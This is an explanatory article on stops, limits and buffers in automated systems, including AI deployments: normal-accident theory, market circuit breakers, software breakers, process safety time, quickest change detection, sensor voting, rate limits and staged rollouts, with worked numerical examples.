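# Circuit breakers, kill switches and deliberate slack in automated AI deployments

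## What stops, limits and buffers are, and why they are added to fast automation

Stops, limits and buffers are devices and rules that keep a fault in an automated system small. Some halt the system, while others slow it down, restrict what it can do, pass control to a person, or leave enough margin that an error does little damage. Stock exchanges, power grids, chemical plants and large software services all use them, and safety researchers have proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Operators add them because automation can act faster than the people responsible for it can notice a mistake. In exchange, they give up some speed, capacity or output even when nothing is wrong.

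Suppose a trading firm uses a model to estimate what each share is worth and automatically buys any share priced below its estimate. Its data supplier switches from dollars to cents without warning. A $40 share now enters the model as 4,000, so every share appears to be priced below its estimate, and the program sends 200 buy orders a second. The operator on duty is reading something else and doesn't look at the screen until half a minute later, after 6,000 orders have gone out. By then, other firms' programs have reacted to the rising prices and started buying too.

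The trading model did exactly what its designers intended with the number 4,000. It has no goals, and no part of it broke. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in much the same way. The lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the onboard software treated these as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut the engines down in mid-descent. The trading model is dangerous because of its speed and its connections. At one order a minute, the operator would have caught the same error after a single purchase.

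### Normal accidents

The best-known account of why speed and connection are dangerous comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a position paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984. His theory rests on two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that parts are so closely linked in time and sequence that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow took the term from mechanics, and the essay *when accidents are normal* quotes his definition of it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". When a system has both properties, an unexpected fault can spread before operators have time to work out what is happening.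 In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defined a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to play safe but the cascade happens anyway.

The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, according to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, while other manufacturers' designs allowed 15 or 30. The tightly coupled design let the reactor keep running when the turbine shut down, which avoided expensive downtime. After the accident, the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, gave up that advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

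Perrow also argues that each safety device adds parts and connections, and so may create accidents that were impossible without it. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. A safety device caused an accident more directly at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. Dulac and colleagues report that in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Three Mile Island so many alarms sounded at once that the operators had to turn some off, and the staff so distrusted a leaky backup cooling system that they vented radioactive gas instead of using it.

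*Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis found that automatic safeguards could fail and complicate the crew's response, and that false alerts could prompt the wrong action. Such cases show that a safeguard can cause harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because investigators seldom write reports about safeguards that worked.

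Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and that systems whose accidents could be catastrophic perhaps should not exist. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (duplicate parts and backup devices), which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the links between parts, which often makes the system simpler. This seems right, and it matters when choosing a safeguard. An automatic halt adds a mechanism with a sensor and failures of its own, whereas a longer gap between steps mostly removes a link.

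A rival school studied organisations that run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US aircraft carriers at sea. One carrier had handled 250,000 arrested landings with no recorded loss of an aircraft due to incorrectly set arresting gear. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a rule that even the lowest-ranked hand on deck must suspend flight operations when he sees cause, without asking first and without punishment if he is wrong.

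Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems were never tightly coupled. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, and air traffic control, another of the school's examples, is safe because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and built in wide spacing between planes. If they are right, the carriers are evidence for slack, meaning spare time, capacity or stock that an operator keeps on purpose. Rochlin and colleagues themselves describe a strategy of running units below capacity so that others can take over when one fails.

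Slack can reduce safety as well as output, because warnings also travel poorly between loosely linked parts of a system. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling during a leak. This caused no serious harm because the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox wrote a memo warning against the practice. According to Perrow, the memo was still circulating within the company when operators at Three Mile Island did the same thing eighteen months after the Davis-Besse leak.

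### The measures, by what they do

Five verbs cover most of the measures in use.

| What it does | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Circuit breaker | An automatic rule halts or blocks activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. |
| Halt | Kill switch | A person shuts off the system, or one of its functions, at once. |
| Slow | Rate limit | A cap restricts how many actions the system may take in a given time. |
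| Slow | Deliberate delay | Each action waits for a fixed time before it takes effect. |
| Confine | Price band | An exchange refuses trades outside a range around a recent reference price. |
| Confine | Staged rollout | Operators release a change to a few machines or users first and widen it only if the measurements stay good. |
| Hand over | Manual override | A person takes control from the automation, or reverses what it is doing, while it runs. |
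| Absorb | Slack | Spare time, capacity or stock takes up a fault, or gives people time to notice it before it spreads. |

These measures would have had very different effects at the trading firm. A rate limit of five orders a second would have limited the firm to 150 orders in the half-minute before the operator looked. If the firm had known about the new data format and tried it on one machine in fifty, about 120 orders would have gone out. A price band of 10 percent around $40 would have blocked purchases above $44 but allowed any number at $43. A one-minute delay on every order would have let the operator cancel them all, but it would also have made the model useless for any trade in which a minute matters. The kill switch does nothing until somebody looks, and any stop helps only if it takes effect before the harm does. A circuit breaker could have acted within the first second if someone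 had set it to count orders or money spent.

A system is in a safe state if it does no further harm once halted, like a lift with its brakes on. Some systems have no safe state to stop in. The Mars Polar Lander had none once its engines were off. The trading firm is not in one either when its program stops, because it still owns thousands of shares at prices it would never have chosen, and somebody has to sell them. At that point, a person who can take over or a reserve of capital is more useful than a second switch.

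Taking over from automation can also go wrong. At Three Mile Island, operators overrode the working emergency cooling and cut it to about half because their instruments did not show that the core was losing water. In the 18 aviation cases that Woods describes, difficulty reconfiguring the automation could make the transfer of control late and abrupt.

### From wiring to markets and software

The term "circuit breaker" comes from electrical wiring. A breaker opens the circuit when the current exceeds a set value, before the wires overheat, and it stays open until someone resets it.

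Finance borrowed the idea after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, in one day. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed to explain the crash, found that bad economic news started the fall and that a kind of automation called portfolio insurance made it worse. To cap investors' losses, portfolio insurers sold mechanically as prices fell, at whatever price they could get. Other institutions sold because they expected more of this selling, and their sales set off another round. That day, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of $2.8 billion more in the futures market.

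The task force recommended trading halts for three reasons. A pause lets traders settle up and check that everyone is solvent. It also gives buyers time to learn that sellers outnumber them and to step in. And a rule known in advance makes investors less likely to believe that they can sell any amount at any moment, which was the mistake behind portfolio insurance. The task force conceded that halts can trap investors in their positions and disrupt their hedges. But it argued that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", because the market had halted anyway when order systems clogged and communication lines jammed.

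It also recommended that linked markets halt together, because a stop in one can move the pressure to another. When the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system became overloaded, traders could no longer buy futures and sell the matching stocks, so the futures market lost much-needed buyers. Futures fell below the value of the stocks, and the gap in turn pulled stock prices down.

US exchanges adopted coordinated trading halts in October 1988. A 250-point fall in the Dow, then about 12 percent, would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall would stop it for two hours. Because the thresholds were set in points and the index kept rising, a 250-point fall was only 3.7 percent by January 1997. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points. On 27 October 1997 the Dow crossed both and the market closed early, although the index had fallen by little more than 7 percent.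 Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, told a Senate subcommittee that the markets had been working efficiently at the time (Levitt 1998, *Testimony of Arthur Levitt*). By his account, the first use of the halts was a false trip, meaning a stop that fires when nothing dangerous is happening. The exchanges have since switched to percentage thresholds and added price bands for individual shares.

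Software circuit breakers address a different problem, which is that one program's failure can spread to others. Large services consist of many programs that call one another over a network. When one stops responding, its callers wait, using up memory and connections until they fail too. According to Semicolony's *Circuit breaker*, Michael Nygard introduced the term for software in his 2007 book *Release It!*, and Netflix's Hystrix library made the pattern standard starting in 2012.

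Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes, with sample code, a breaker that sits between a program and the service it calls. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that calls pass through. While closed, the breaker counts failed calls and resets the count to zero after a success. When the count reaches a threshold, five in the sample code, the breaker opens, and further calls immediately return an error without reaching the service. After a wait, which Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes as time for the system to fix the fault, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a trial call through. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and otherwise opens again for another wait. In Fowler's sample code, a call times out after a hundredth of a second and the wait lasts a tenth of a second, so the breaker can open and test for recovery before a person could notice the failure.

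The three kinds of breaker restart differently. A person resets a household breaker, the 1988 market halt ended after a set time, and a software breaker tests whether the fault has gone. While a software breaker is open, the calling program needs a fallback, and *Circuit Breaker* suggests queuing a card payment for later or showing slightly stale data. A software breaker also protects only against the kinds of failure it counts. At the invented trading firm, the exchange accepted each order promptly, so every call succeeded and a breaker that counted failed calls would have let orders through all morning.

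In AI, "circuit breakers" can mean a training technique that alters a language model's internal representations (the patterns of activity inside it) to interrupt harmful output, as well as an outside control that halts or slows a running system. Proposals for outside controls lean heavily on Perrow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes up Maas's argument that even narrow AI is prone to normal accidents because it is complex and opaque and interacts quickly, and lists restrictions on autonomy and interaction speed among the remedies. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) restates a dilemma from the theory, that decentralising a system loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, draws on the other school and holds that in high-risk uses the people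 and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

A more accurate model does not replace stops, limits and buffers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes many approaches to AI safety for confusing safety with better functioning. The trading firm's model, for example, would still have mistaken cents for dollars even if it had been the best in the industry. Woods, who writes about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), traces this danger to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning that a literal-minded machine does what would be right in the world it models, while the world it is actually in is different.

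## Theory: when an automatic stop is fast enough to help

An automatic stop prevents harm only if it takes effect before the fault has done all its damage. The response time is the total time needed to detect the fault, decide to stop, and make the stop take effect. Detection latency is the part of that time before the fault is detected. At the trading firm that mistook cents for dollars, the operator's detection latency alone was half a minute. Even if a circuit breaker detected the fault within a second, its stop command might wait ten seconds behind queued orders, and the firm would still buy another 2,000 lots of shares.

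### Process safety time

Safety engineers call the time available the process safety time. The term comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and chemical plants and refineries use it when they apply a related standard, IEC 61511. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industry association EEMUA, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. According to the entry, the safety system should be fast enough even in the worst case.

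Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which uses the term fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), this is the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The standard requires the time to detect the fault plus the time to reach a safe state to be less than this interval, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024).

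*Functional Safety* (2003), the International Electrotechnical Commission's guidance on the process-industry standard, gives the example of a safety function that closes a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. Suppose the vessel normally runs at 80 bar and bursts at 130, and a fault makes the pressure rise by 2 bar a second until the valve is shut. The pressure would take 25 seconds to reach the bursting point, and this is the process safety time. It takes 10 seconds to reach the trip point (the value at which the stop fires), which leaves 15 seconds for a valve that needs 5. With the trip point at 122 bar, only 4 seconds would remain and the valve would close too late. With the trip point at 84 bar, the valve would start to close 8 seconds sooner than at 100, but ordinary fluctuations might repeatedly shut the plant down.

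The choice of what to measure matters as much as the choice of trip point. The IEC warns against relying on a level sensor to back up a pressure sensor, because the vessel may already have exceeded its pressure limit by the time the level reads high.

Engineers don't all measure process safety time from the same moment. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) counts from the trip point, because nobody may know when a fault began. That would make the invented vessel's process safety time 15 seconds instead of 25. Confusing the two measures can be dangerous, because a common rule of thumb allows the safety equipment half of the process safety time. Equipment allowed half of 25 seconds could take 12.5 seconds to act, but if the trip point were 110 bar, the vessel would burst 10 seconds after the pressure reached it. For this reason, the consultants on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*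 find the standard definition only partly helpful and propose specifying a maximum response time for the equipment instead.

According to Dearden, the spare half allows for equipment slowing down with age, as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A response time that doubles over ten years grows by about 7 percent a year. He finds that disconcertingly high for a whole safety function, and suggests allowing only 0.5 percent for parts such as electrical switches that should hardly slow down at all. The end of the interval can be uncertain too. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers in the car industry rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

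The same arithmetic applies to software. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts the car standard's intervals to networked devices, where the event to avoid is a system failure. A system's layout also affects its response time. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* describes how, when a car spreads one function over many components, each component adds delay. A central computer responds faster but is a single point of failure.

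People are usually the slowest part of a shutdown. Under IEC guidance, a plant may claim that an alarm and an operator's response cut a risk by at most a factor of ten, unless the whole chain from sensor to shutdown switch meets the standard. Even to claim that much, the plant must document that the operator has enough time to act.

### Three shapes of damage

A stop either prevents a vessel from bursting or comes too late. Damage from software often builds up over time, so the value of a faster stop depends on how the damage accumulates.

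If the loss grows steadily, each minute saved is worth the same, so a late stop still helps. Knight Capital, a US trading firm whose software sent out unwanted orders in 2012, lost roughly $10 million a minute. Stopping five minutes earlier would have saved about $50 million, whether early or late in the incident.

If the number of affected machines doubles every d seconds, a fault that starts on one machine reaches 2^(t/d) machines after t seconds. Stopping it after 5d seconds instead of 10d limits the damage to 32 machines instead of 1,024, a 32-fold reduction. A faster stop helps only if it comes before the fault has reached every machine. If that takes 16 doublings, cutting the response time from 40d to 20d doesn't reduce the damage.

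The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, spread across the internet on 25 January 2003. The 376-byte program exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes, so an hour's delay let it grow only about threefold.

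The table compares a fault that doubles at Slammer's rate with two invented faults, one that reaches 100 machines a minute and one that reaches every machine within five seconds. Each can affect 75,000 machines.

| Stop takes effect after | Steady, 100 a minute | Doubling every 8.5 seconds | Everything within 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 seconds | 71 | 32 | 75,000 |
| 85 seconds | 142 | 1,024 | 75,000 |
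| 170 seconds | 283 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |

The doubling column assumes a single starting machine and constant growth. Slammer took longer to reach the last machines it infected because its own traffic clogged the networks.

Within an hour, which is quick for people, many network operators blocked the type of traffic that carried the worm. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. They concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. Researchers have since tested automatic containment in simulations.

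When a fault spreads by doubling, tolerating more damage gives an operator little extra time to respond. If infections start with one machine and double every 8.5 seconds, an operator who can tolerate 1,024 infected machines has 85 seconds. Tolerating twice as many adds only 8.5 seconds, whereas it would double the available time if the damage grew at a constant rate.

When a fault reaches everything within seconds, as when an operator sends a bad setting to every server at once, a later stop can only prevent the fault from being repeated. That can still be useful if the next update would send the same setting again, but the stop must stay in place. IEC warns that a safety system that restarts a process by itself as soon as the readings return to normal may create a hazard, and advises that a restart should normally require a person's action.

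### Why faster detection means more false trips

The easiest way to shorten detection latency is to make the detector more sensitive, but a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that studies this tradeoff. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Walter Shewhart's early method raised an alarm as soon as one reading fell outside fixed limits. It ignored all earlier readings, so it could be very slow to detect a small change.

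E. S. Page's cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, uses the earlier readings. For each new reading, it calculates how many times more likely that reading would be with the fault than without it, takes the logarithm of this ratio, and adds it to a running total. The total is never allowed to fall below zero. In normal operation the amounts added are negative on average, so the total stays low. After a fault they are positive on average, so the total climbs until it crosses a threshold and the alarm sounds.

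The average climb per reading after a fault is the information per observation, I, which statisticians measure in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If the threshold is b, the climb takes about b/I observations. Halme and Koivunen give a simple guarantee for false alarms: in normal operation, the average wait for one is at least e^b observations. To wait at least γ observations between false alarms, an operator can therefore set b to ln γ, and this gives

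delay ≈ ln γ / I.

Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, this is close to the best any method can do, measured by worst-case average delay. Much of his early work on the subject came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*).

If each observation carries 0.1 nats, allowing one false alarm per 10,000 observations implies a delay of about 92 observations, and allowing one per million implies about 138. False alarms become a hundred times rarer, while the delay grows by half. In a system that produces 100 observations a second, however, the first rate means a false alarm every 100 seconds, and the second means one every 2.8 hours. Limiting false alarms to one a year would require a delay of about 219 observations, or 2.2 seconds.

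The formula also gives the longest possible interval between false alarms for a given detection delay. If the harm occurs 50 observations after the fault, the detector's delay must be 50 or less, even if shutdown is instant. At 0.1 nats per observation, the interval between false alarms can then be no more than about e^5, or 148 observations. At 100 observations a second, the system would trip falsely about every second and a half, too often for any operator to leave the stop switched on.

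Better measurements help more than a different threshold. If readings follow a bell curve, a fault that shifts the average by 0.45 standard deviations carries about 0.1 nats of information per observation. A sensor with half the noise would quadruple that and, at one false alarm per 10,000 observations, cut the delay from 92 to 23 observations.

These figures assume that successive readings are independent and that the designer knows what readings look like with and without the fault. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) shows how far real detectors can fall short. It tested detectors meant to catch the moment a language model starts making things up, using 2,700 texts, 943 of which contained at least one made-up passage. The detectors' features carried an estimated 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), so the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens at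 one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens and caught only 24 to 30 percent of the cases. Counting each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text raised the average delay to 56 to 66 tokens.

The made-up passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm would typically come as the passage was ending. The texts were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens is roughly one for every text with nothing wrong in it. A detector that assumed bell curves for all 33 features did worse still, at about 41 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score his detector learned, which used less than a quarter of the information he had estimated. Recalibrating the detector's confidence did not change this.

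### When stopping pays

How many false alarms an operator should accept depends on what a halt costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, C the cost of a needless halt and L the loss that a halt avoids when the alarm is true. Stopping gains L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays if pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranged, the condition is

p > C / (C + L).

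If a needless halt costs $10,000 and a timely one saves $990,000, stopping pays whenever the alarm has more than a 1 percent chance of being true. The stop can still be worthwhile even if 95 alarms in 100 are false. But L includes only the loss that the stop can still prevent. If $950,000 has already gone by the time the halt takes effect, L falls to $40,000 and the required probability rises to 20 percent, so an alarm with a 5 percent chance of being true would justify the early halt but not the late one.

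The probability p that an alarm is true depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose one fault occurs per million observations and the detector always catches it. With a false alarm every 10,000 observations, there are about 100 false alarms for each true one, so p is just under 1 percent and halting is not quite worthwhile even in the early case. With a false alarm every million observations, p is about 50 percent and halting is worthwhile in both cases.

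This rule compares stopping now with not stopping at all. A detector can also wait for one more observation, which is worthwhile if waiting does little harm and the next reading is likely to show whether there is a fault. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev solved a version of this problem in which a fault that has not yet begun is equally likely to begin at each step. Halme and Koivunen report that he found the best policy is still to stop once the probability of a fault crosses a fixed threshold. The threshold depends on how the designer weighs false alarms against delay.

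When losses are steady, the best sensitivity for the detector balances the cost of false alarms against the cost of delay. If a fault occurs every N observations and each observation of delay costs r, the total cost per fault is about CN/γ for false alarms plus r ln γ / I for delay, which is smallest when γ = CNI/r. Suppose a needless halt costs C = $10,000, a fault occurs every million observations, I is 0.1 nats per observation and r is $100. The best setting is then one false alarm per 10 million observations, with a delay of about 161 observations. If delay costs a hundred times as much, the best setting is one false alarm per 100,000 observations, with a delay of about 115. So when losses are steady, even a very high cost of delay justifies only a moderately faster detector.

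This changes if damage doubles every 20 observations, because a delay of 138 observations instead of 92 then makes the damage nearly five times as large. For losses that compound in this way, such as those from cascades in power grids and communication networks, Vincent Poor found the best modification of CUSUM. Halme and Koivunen describe it as adding a constant to the running total at every step, so that evidence that builds slowly still reaches the threshold.

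Slammer was an easy case for this rule because few legitimate programs used the network port it attacked, so blocking that port disrupted almost nothing. Moore and colleagues argue that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

### Voting between sensors

A second sensor can reduce missed trips, but whether it also reduces false trips depends on the voting rule. In one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can stop the system, while two-out-of-three voting requires two of three sensors to signal a stop. IEC notes that both arrangements can still stop the system when one sensor has failed dangerously, meaning that sensor would miss the hazard.

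The standard approximations come from counting the ways sensors can fail. If each sensor fails silently λ times a year and engineers test it every T years, the chance that it has failed by time t after a test is about λt, which averages λT/2 between tests. One-out-of-two voting misses a hazard only if both sensors have failed, so the average chance of a miss is the average of (λt)², or about (λT)²/3. Two-out-of-three voting misses a hazard if any of the three possible pairs has failed, which is about three times as likely.

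Suppose each sensor raises a false signal s times a year and staff need R years to repair it. With one-out-of-two voting, either sensor can trip the system, so false trips are twice as frequent as with a single sensor. With two-out-of-three voting, a false trip occurs only if a second sensor raises a false signal before staff have repaired the first.

The examples in the table use λ = 0.02 a year, a yearly test, s = 0.1 a year and a three-day repair.

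| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Example | False trips a year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 1 in 100 | s | Once in 10 years |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2s | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 1 in 2,500 | 6s²R | Once in about 2,000 years |

One-out-of-two voting suits a plant where a missed trip would be disastrous but a false trip would only be a nuisance. Two-out-of-three voting eliminates almost all false trips, but it needs a third sensor and gives up some protection against missed trips. It is also slightly slower because it waits for a second sensor to respond, while one-out-of-two voting acts on the first.

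The figures in the table are too optimistic because they assume that sensors fail independently. If 5 percent of failures hit all the sensors at once, the chance of a missed trip rises to about 1 in 1,600 for one-out-of-two voting and 1 in 1,200 for two-out-of-three, and two-out-of-three voting produces a false trip about once in 180 years. The IEC warns that whole safety systems have the same problem. In its example, two systems that each reduce a risk about 3,300-fold would not together reduce it ten-million-fold, because lightning, frozen air lines or a mistake in the shared specification could disable both. It suggests a simpler second system built from different components.

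Copies of a software monitor are especially likely to fail together. If the trading firm had run three copies of a check that compared each share's price with the model's estimate, all three would have read the same wrong data and marked the shares as cheap.

### Unmeasured faults and missing safe states

If a fault changes nothing the sensor measures, the detection latency has no upper limit. The information per observation in the delay formula is then zero, so the detector cannot respond to the fault at any threshold, and any alarm is a coincidence.

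IEC gives the example of a tank whose single level sensor serves both the ordinary controller and the safety system. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to let in more liquid, and the safety system, which receives the same low reading, does not detect that the tank is too full. A separate sensor for the safety system would remove this dependence. According to the guidance, designers will normally need one for all but the lowest grade of safety function.

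Even a fast and accurate automatic stop must leave the system in a safe state. A partly automated car might reach one by parking somewhere safe or by handing control to the driver, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023). If the driver has to take over, the response time includes the driver's reaction time.

Engineers call a system without a safe state fail-operational, because it must keep working after a fault. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a driving system that cannot become safe just by switching off. When its main channel fails, a backup with limited functions takes over for a limited time and slows the car down. The timing condition still applies, but to the changeover. The selection logic must choose the correct channel, and the backup must be in control, before the fault-tolerant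 time interval runs out.

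## Theory: what rate limits, staged rollouts and human review cost

When no stop can act within the process safety time, an operator can still limit how much the system does before it stops. Rate limits and staged rollouts do this, as does human review, which holds an action until someone has looked at it. All three also slow the system when nothing is wrong.

### Rate limits

The usual way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. A counter gains tokens at a steady rate r, up to a maximum b, and each action uses one token. If none is left, *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, gives three options: delay the action until a token arrives, drop it, or let it through with a mark so that equipment further along can give it low priority.

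The counter starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rT more in a time T. A faulty program can therefore complete at most

b + rT

actions before a stop takes effect at time T. With b = 20, r = 1 a second and a stop after 10 minutes, this comes to 20 + 600 = 620 actions. At 200 orders a second, the trading firm's program would have sent 120,000 in the same time. The limit also makes the damage grow steadily, so a late stop still helps. Researchers have measured in simulations how well this works against computer worms.

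The response time determines whether the bucket size or the refill rate matters more. If a circuit breaker stops the program after 5 seconds, 20 of the 25 actions come from the initial burst, so a smaller bucket would help most. If the stop takes 10 minutes, the burst is only 3 percent of the total, and a lower refill rate would help more.

Rate limits can delay or block legitimate bursts. If the firm has good reason to send 100 orders at once, 20 go out immediately and the last one waits 80 seconds. If the limiter drops orders instead of delaying them, 80 never go out. A bucket of 100 tokens would let the whole burst through, but it would also raise the worst case from 620 actions to 700. Unused allowance doesn't build up beyond the size of the bucket or transfer to other programs. If ten programs each have a limit of one action a second and only one is busy, nine-tenths of the permitted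 capacity goes unused.

Separate limits on ten programs also allow a high combined total. A fault in data they all share could make every program reach its limit at once, for a total of 6,200 actions in 10 minutes, so an operator worried about shared faults needs a limit on the total as well. A second bucket for each program can tighten the limit over longer periods. If it held 200 tokens and gained one every 10 seconds, it would change nothing for the first 200 seconds but would cut each program's 10-minute maximum from 620 actions to 260.

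A token bucket that counts actions does not limit the harm a single action can do. An order for a million shares uses one token, the same as an order for ten. Network engineers handle large packets by requiring one token per byte, and the firm could similarly require one token per $1,000. Its maximum loss over 10 minutes would then be $620,000. But an order can't use more tokens than the bucket holds, so with a bucket of 20 the firm could never place an order above $20,000. For other harms, a program can't measure the size in advance. A command that deletes a customer database is one short line of text, and the only protection at that point is to forbid it or have someone check it first.

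### Staged rollouts

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, calls the first small group in a staged rollout the canary. If a new version receives 5 percent of the traffic and fails 20 percent of those requests, only 1 percent of all requests fail. Engineers have to compare the new version's error rate with the old version's, because a 1 percent error rate across the whole service might look like ordinary noise.

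Rare faults take a larger sample to detect. If a fault hits one request in N, the chance that it hits none of n requests is (1 − 1/N)^n, or about e^(−n/N). This falls to about 5 percent when n is 3N, so a fault that hits one request in 10,000 needs about 30,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the same rule for estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a given complication can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below 3 in 100.

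Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and spends an hour at each stage. The new version fails one request in 10,000.

| Share of traffic | Requests to the new version in an hour | Expected failures | Chance that the fault appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 1 | 63 percent |
| 10 percent | 100,000 | 10 | Over 99.99 percent |
| 50 percent | 500,000 | 50 | Almost certain |
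| 100 percent | 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

If engineers check at the end of each hour and withdraw the version once the fault has appeared, the first stage causes one failed request on average. The fault has a 37 percent chance of causing no failures in that stage, in which case the second stage causes ten on average. The expected damage is about 4.7 failed requests, compared with 100 if everyone receives the version for the first hour. Engineers may not recognise a fault from one failure, because services produce other errors too. If they need five failures within a stage before they act, the expected damage rises to about 12, an eighth of the damage from a full release.

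Faults take longer to detect in a small stage. At full release the service would process the necessary 30,000 requests in under two minutes, while at 1 percent it would need three hours. About three requests would fail in either case. Staging reduces the number of failures after that point. If people take half an hour to notice the failures and withdraw the version, another 50 requests fail at full release, compared with an average of half a request at 1 percent. Staging therefore helps most where the response is slow.

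A staged rollout does little against very rare faults. A fault that hits one request in 10 million has only a 6 percent chance of appearing in the 610,000 requests of the first three stages, but it causes two or three failures a day at full traffic. Even if all 610,000 requests succeed, that rules out only failure rates above about one in 200,000, which would mean 118 failures a day at full traffic.

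Staging also delays every good release. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) report in *SQR* that a new feature at LinkedIn went through an average of four stages lasting about six days each, almost a month in all. The company ran more than 5,000 such experiments a year. Much of this waiting did not make the releases safer. If a change cuts revenue by 1 percent, LinkedIn cannot detect the loss by exposing 10 percent of traffic to the change, even for two weeks. Exposing 50 percent for two days would reveal the loss and lose less revenue, because the change would affect the equivalent of one full day's traffic instead of 1.4.

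The comparison is more precise at 50 percent because its precision depends on the size of both groups. If a share q of traffic goes to the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at 50 percent, 11 at 10 percent and 101 at 1 percent. A very small stage can therefore reveal crashes, but its measurements are too imprecise to detect small losses. For this reason, Xu and colleagues advise moving quickly to 50 percent once the risk looks low and staying there for at least a week.

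The operator can also size each stage according to how much damage they are willing to accept. In *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023), the operator sets a total damage budget and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. An algorithm then makes each stage as large as the results so far allow, up to half of the users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a similar method.

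A rough calculation shows that a rollout doesn't need a long series of small steps to catch faults that show up at once. An operator who can accept 2,000 failed requests, and fears a version that fails 20 percent of the time, can start with 10,000 requests. If none fail, the true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the next stage could cover more than six million requests before reaching 2,000 failures.

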